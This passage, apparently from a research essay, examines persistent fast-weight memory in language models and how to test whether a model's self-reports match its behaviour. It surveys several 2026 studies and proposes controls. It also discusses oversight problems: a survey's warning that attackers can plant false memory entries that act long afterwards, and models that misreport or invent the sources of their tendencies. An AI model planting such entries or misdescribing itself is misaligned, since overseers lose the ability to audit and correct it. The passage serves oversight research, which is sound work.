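None of these models had an outer loop that prepared its slow weights for such updates, so the zero recall does not carry over to TTT models. But it does show that a model can score well on a memory test that measures only probabilities and still be unable to use that memory. Similarly, the end-to-end TTT model predicted books well but failed to recall pass-keys.

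### Learning that nobody asks about

Song and colleagues would count an unprompted change in behaviour as evidence of memory. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for such changes. In each of its 300 short conversations, a model learns something, processes unrelated or misleading material, and then faces a situation where the lesson applies. The model gets no reminder, and only its first attempt is scored.

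The items come in three kinds. In the first, the model learns a rule that goes against habit, such as giving a tool the destination before the source, and has to apply it after 10 to 15 distracting turns. The second kind tests priming. The model reads an evocative paragraph, for instance about a volcanic eruption, and later invents a name or slogan. A judge model measures how much of the theme shows up compared with a control conversation that began with a dry technical text. In the third kind, a tool or file type keeps failing, and the model should avoid it the next time without being told.

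Among 17 models, mostly from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 65.3%. The models did better when they had to adopt a preference (75.0%) than when they had to hold something back (17.6%). They almost never learned to drop jargon after a user had shown confusion (4%). The comparison with five doctoral students, who reportedly scored 100%, is unreliable. The priming score measures the strength of an influence on a scale whose top band ends at 95, so a person cannot get 100% on it. It also lowers the models' totals, and without it DeepSeek-R1 would average 73%.

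These results are not evidence about fast weights, because the models were frozen and the whole conversation, about 500 tokens, stayed in the context window. No one asked the models what they had learned, either. The design is still useful because it has an unannounced trigger, scores only the first attempt and, for priming, includes a matched control.

Qin and colleagues also tried agents that store text notes, with uneven results. One agent gained 3.9 points over the model it was built on, another gained 2.3, and a third lost 2.1 because its score on learned rules fell from 51% to 27%. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), a text summary of useful lessons also failed to help agents based on Qwen3.5-9B. They succeeded in 51.4% of tasks without help, 49.3% with the summary in the prompt, and 54.3% after a LoRA update had absorbed the same summary. The agents could have quoted the summary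 when it was in the prompt, but it improved their results only through the LoRA update. The differences are only a few points, but they are a reason to measure what a model does separately from what it can report.

### Writing, removing and asking

The test needs a fast-weight model that can follow instructions. One version uses a fact, with a user mentioning early in the session that she cannot eat peanuts. The other uses a tendency, with the session containing fifty lottery choices in which she always approves of the risky option, though no one states the pattern. In both versions, unrelated text follows until the relevant passage has left the context window.

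Text that has left the attention window can still influence the model through attention. In a network with sliding-window attention, each layer can pass information back one window's length, so 24 layers with windows of 8,000 tokens could in principle relay a trace over 192,000 tokens. The experimenter should therefore load the saved fast weights into an empty window and keep them fixed during the questions, as *MoNe* (2026) does when it reads its memory for an answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes a comparable precaution with ordinary models whose computation the experimenters have disturbed. One condition removes the task and the model's own answer from the context before the model reflects, which separates the effect of delay from the effect of rereading.

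Three measurements follow, each on a fresh copy of the saved state, so that one answer cannot give away the next:

- For behaviour, the user asks for a satay recipe, or for a choice between two lotteries.
- For the content report, she asks whether there is anything she can't eat, or how the model tends to choose.
- For the source report, she asks how the model knows, and it picks from a list.

The true source of the fact has to vary, because if it were always the user, a model that always answers "you told me" would get full marks. The fact should come from the user in a third of the sessions, from a document she pasted in another third, and from the model's own earlier output in the rest. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary Gemma 3 and Llama models attributed items to the right source almost perfectly when they judged them one at a time. After a delay,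 they became better at recognising items from outside than items they had generated themselves. So a score on one kind of source would not predict the score on another.

The experimenter also has to ask the same questions while the passage is still in the context window. If the model gets a question wrong at that point, it has trouble with the question itself, so a wrong answer later would not be evidence about its memory.

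### Four controls

The simplest control is a copy of the model with its memory reset, given the same questions and the same visible text. Its answers can come only from the slow weights and the text it sees. If it also leaves out the peanuts, perhaps because its usual recipe has none, the omission is not evidence of memory.

The earlier comparison of peanuts and shellfish can be run as a transplant. The experimenter loads the memory of a user with the other allergy, and the model's answer should change to match. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) runs transplants in video models, replacing the content a model reads from memory while leaving the query, the selected locations, the number of entries and all earlier computation unchanged. Besides a genuine memory of the wrong scene, it tries substitutes that keep only the general form of a memory. A fast-weight version could use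 the average of many users' memories. If the model described its user just as well with the average as with her own memory, it would be describing what users have in common.

For tendencies, the experimenter should also ask how AI agents in general would choose. Blandfort and Pawar used this control on untouched models. They argue that a fair score should count only the part of the behaviour specific to one model. For a fast-weight memory, that part is the difference in behaviour between the copy with the memory and the reset copy.

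The last control is a second model that is given only the visible text. Singh and colleagues describe two such criteria. The weaker one requires a model to predict itself better than another model with the same information can. The stricter one requires it to beat any process that an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. A reset copy already provides part of this control, since it has the same slow weights and the same text. A stronger second model can catch hints that the reset copy misses, and it matters most when the questions come in the original session, with the recipes and remarks still in view.

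Singh and colleagues also mention self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would do and then describes that. A model could pass the content question about lotteries by imagining a choice and reporting it. It would also pass the transplant, because the new memory would change the imagined choice. But imagining a choice doesn't reveal where the inclination came from, so the source question is harder to pass without a stored trace of the source.

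### An invented result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter runs 100 sessions with the risky-lottery memory and 100 with a reset memory. In each session, one copy of the model makes a choice, and a separate copy picks "risk-seeking" or "cautious" to describe itself. For a copy that carries the habit, "risk-seeking" is correct. A reset copy has learned no habit, so the rate at which reset copies pick "risk-seeking" is the baseline for guessing.

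The standard error tells how much a difference between two percentages typically varies by chance:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the choices this is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

| Invented data | Memory reset | Memory kept | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 6.4 points |
| Correct self-descriptions | 50% | 54% | 4 points | 7.1 points |

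The difference in choices is 4.7 standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance, so the memory changed the behaviour. The difference in descriptions is about half a standard error. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in more than half of experiments like this.

The model may still have a modest ability to describe the habit, since two standard errors either side of the 4-point difference gives a range from −10 to 18 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points would require about 2,400 sessions in each group. Even if that difference were confirmed, the memory would have led to a correct description in only four more sessions out of a hundred.

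The data support a narrower claim, that the memory changed the model's choices more than its descriptions of itself. The gap between the two effects is 26 points, with a standard error of about 9.5 if the two measures came from separate sessions. Even this claim depends on the check with the passage still in view. If the model calls itself risk-seeking in only 60% of sessions when it can see the fifty choices, then 54% from memory is not a bad result, and the difficulty is in the question itself.

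The standard errors also assume that the sessions are independent, so each session needs its own text. A hundred runs with one text would only show results for that text.

### Memory that ends with the text and memory that lasts

Most published designs reset the memory at the start of each sequence, as *METTA* (2026) describes for TTT in general, so a habit learned in one conversation cannot carry over to the next.

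Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, describe a system called TMEM. The agent works until its context reaches a limit, for example 4,096 tokens. It then writes questions and answers about what has happened, trains a small LoRA on them for five passes, and clears the text from its context. The LoRA accumulates these updates throughout the episode, which may cover many sessions of a long conversation, but each new episode starts from the base weights.

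With Qwen3-8B, TMEM scored 41.9 on LongMemEval-S, which tests questions about long chat histories and scores answers by how many words they share with the correct one. The best text-based memory in the comparison scored 31.7. Since TMEM clears the text, many of its right answers must come from the LoRA. This is evidence that weights changed during use can support content reports, at least when the question names the item. The result depended on how the facts were written into the weights. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the raw text with the ordinary next-token loss, it scored 10.4, compared with 41.2 when they trained it on questions and answers. Training on questions and answers in effect had the agent rehearse its reports while it stored the facts.

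TMEM changes only the last four layers, which may be too late in the network for the kind of self-description that LoRAs on Gemma's middle layers produced. Ren and colleagues did not ask the agent to describe its habits. SEAL is a system in which a model trains on data it generates. Song and colleagues place it at the middle level of their scale because nobody had tested it with one-off facts from users, corrections and delay.

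Two designs from late 2026 carry memory from session to session. Both use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another, to turn conversations into a LoRA without any gradient steps during use. The LoRA stays fixed while the model answers, so these systems sit between fast weights and ordinary fine-tuning. In RPMem, which Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, developed at Fudan University and Alibaba, the memory h after session t is

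h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) q_t

where q_t is a compressed version of the session and z_t, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory stays. If z were 0.8 throughout, the first session would make up 41% of the memory after five sessions and the second only 10%. The result is again a sum that does not keep its terms.

*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) describes CLAM, a system that pairs a similar LoRA with a store of text excerpts. The paper's results on LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, show what the weights can supply without the text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

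| Memory available | Gemma-2-2B, all questions | Gemma-2-2B, time questions | Qwen3-4B, all questions | Qwen3-4B, time questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 21.9 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 5.9 |
| Text excerpts only | 40.6 | 19.6 | 40.6 | 22.7 |
| Both | 47.7 | 27.4 | 51.6 | 31.8 |

The LoRA and the excerpts together beat the excerpts alone, so the LoRA adds something the excerpts lack. But by itself it was almost useless for questions about time, even though its training had included such questions. With the excerpts, the models answered time questions about half as often as questions overall, and with only the LoRA, about a quarter as often. These questions asked when something happened in a user's life, whereas a source report concerns when and how the model learned it. Still, this is the closest published hint that weights lose information about when something happened faster than information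 about what happened.

### When a self-description goes out of date

A model's description of itself comes mostly from training that ended before anyone used it. An assistant trained to say that it does not learn from conversations would be wrong from its first session with a persistent memory. An assistant that learned to call itself cautious could keep doing so while choosing the risky option four times in five, like the copy in the invented example. Vaugrante and colleagues' smaller models, which described themselves as more reformed than they were, show how this might look in slow weights.

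Copies of one model would also diverge. If one copy spent a year with a tax adviser and another with a day trader, their slow weights would still contain the same statements about what "I" am like, but those statements might soon fit one copy better than the other. Evaluations published for the model would describe the common starting point. If both copies gave the same generic answer when asked about themselves, a user comparing them could not tell which had changed.

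Zhao and colleagues designed RPMem's memory to survive the replacement of the language model. They train a new decoder for the new model and keep the accumulated memory, so the new model acts on sessions that its predecessor had. If it says "you told me last spring", the memory does come from that session, but the network producing the sentence wasn't there. An experimenter who scores source reports has to decide in advance whether to count that answer as correct.

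A model may also misjudge where a tendency came from, because a fast-weight memory changes the activations without marking the change as remembered. If months with one insistent user had taught a model to favour a certain kind of investment, and someone asked why, the model might attribute the preference to its training, the user's stated goals or the merits of the investment. In a suggestive parallel, Claude invented reasons for a planted word in Lindsey's experiment on activations.

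An outsider cannot tell where an answer came from by reading it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point about ordinary models that look up documents. If a document was also in the training data, the answer looks the same whether the model read the document or recalled it. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal representations with and without the document. A developer can similarly test a fast-weight memory by running the model with and without it.

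### What developers can do from outside

Engineers can save a model's memory state as a file before and after a session, ask the model the same questions with each version, and attribute any systematic difference to what the model stored during the session. Resetting the memory state is certain to remove a bad habit, but it also erases everything else the model had learned about the user.

Removing a single item is harder. In a purely additive matrix, an engineer who still had the sentence could recompute its product v kᵀ and subtract it. Under the delta rule, later writes depended on what the memory already returned, so subtraction doesn't fully remove the sentence's effect. Removing it completely means going back to a state saved before the sentence and reprocessing everything after it, which requires keeping the texts that the memory was meant to replace. RPMem allows removal with less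 computation. A developer who had kept the compressed version of each session could leave one out and recompute the sum, though that archive would grow with every session.

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Titans-type memory makes it hard to delete single facts, as European data-protection law can require, and hard to trace outputs to their sources. The paper advocates a rival memory made of separate records, so its comparison may be biased, but the way Titans-type memory sums its writes supports both criticisms. It suggests a sensible compromise in which a neural memory could hold style and general patterns, while factual claims would go into records with a field for their origin. Zhao and colleagues, who favour weights, also grant that stored text remains valuable when a question needs exact evidence and a source.

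*Imprint Reader* (2026) works on describing the factual and behavioural changes made by weight updates it has not seen before, much as introspection adapters do for fine-tuned models. A similar program might describe a saved memory state in words, without relying on the model's own account.

The main obstacle is the number of memories to test. If a million users each had their own persistent memory, one round of Yoshida and colleagues' safety test, which uses 1,523 requests per model, would take about 1.5 billion requests, and each result would be out of date after that user's next session. Developers would have to test a sample of the memories, or only those that had changed most from the starting point.

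### Deployment and oversight

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses its certification. A released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one particular set of stored weights. The paper proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, so these documents would still refer to the right file. But a safety review is a finding about behaviour, and if the updates change behaviour, the finding may no longer be true even though the file is identical.

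*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more work on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding it, and it calls rollback the rarest ability. It also warns that an attacker can plant a false entry in an ordinary conversation that takes effect long afterwards. An investigator can search text records for such an entry, but in a summed memory would have to guess what it was and test for it. The survey proposes scoring agents on how they change, correct and delete what they keep, as well as on the quality of their answers.

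Alibaba researchers helped develop two weight-based memory systems, TMEM and RPMem, and Google researchers developed another, Titans. All three are for research, and as of early December 2026 no widely used model was publicly known to carry weight changes from one of a user's sessions to the next, though a company could have added this feature without announcing it.

The released Qwen3.5 models that Fan and colleagues studied already have fast weights, in the narrower sense, in their Gated DeltaNet layers. Their weights are openly available and they can follow instructions, so an experimenter could save, reset and transplant the fast-weight matrices. They also have full-attention layers, whose cache the experimenter would have to clear before asking the questions.
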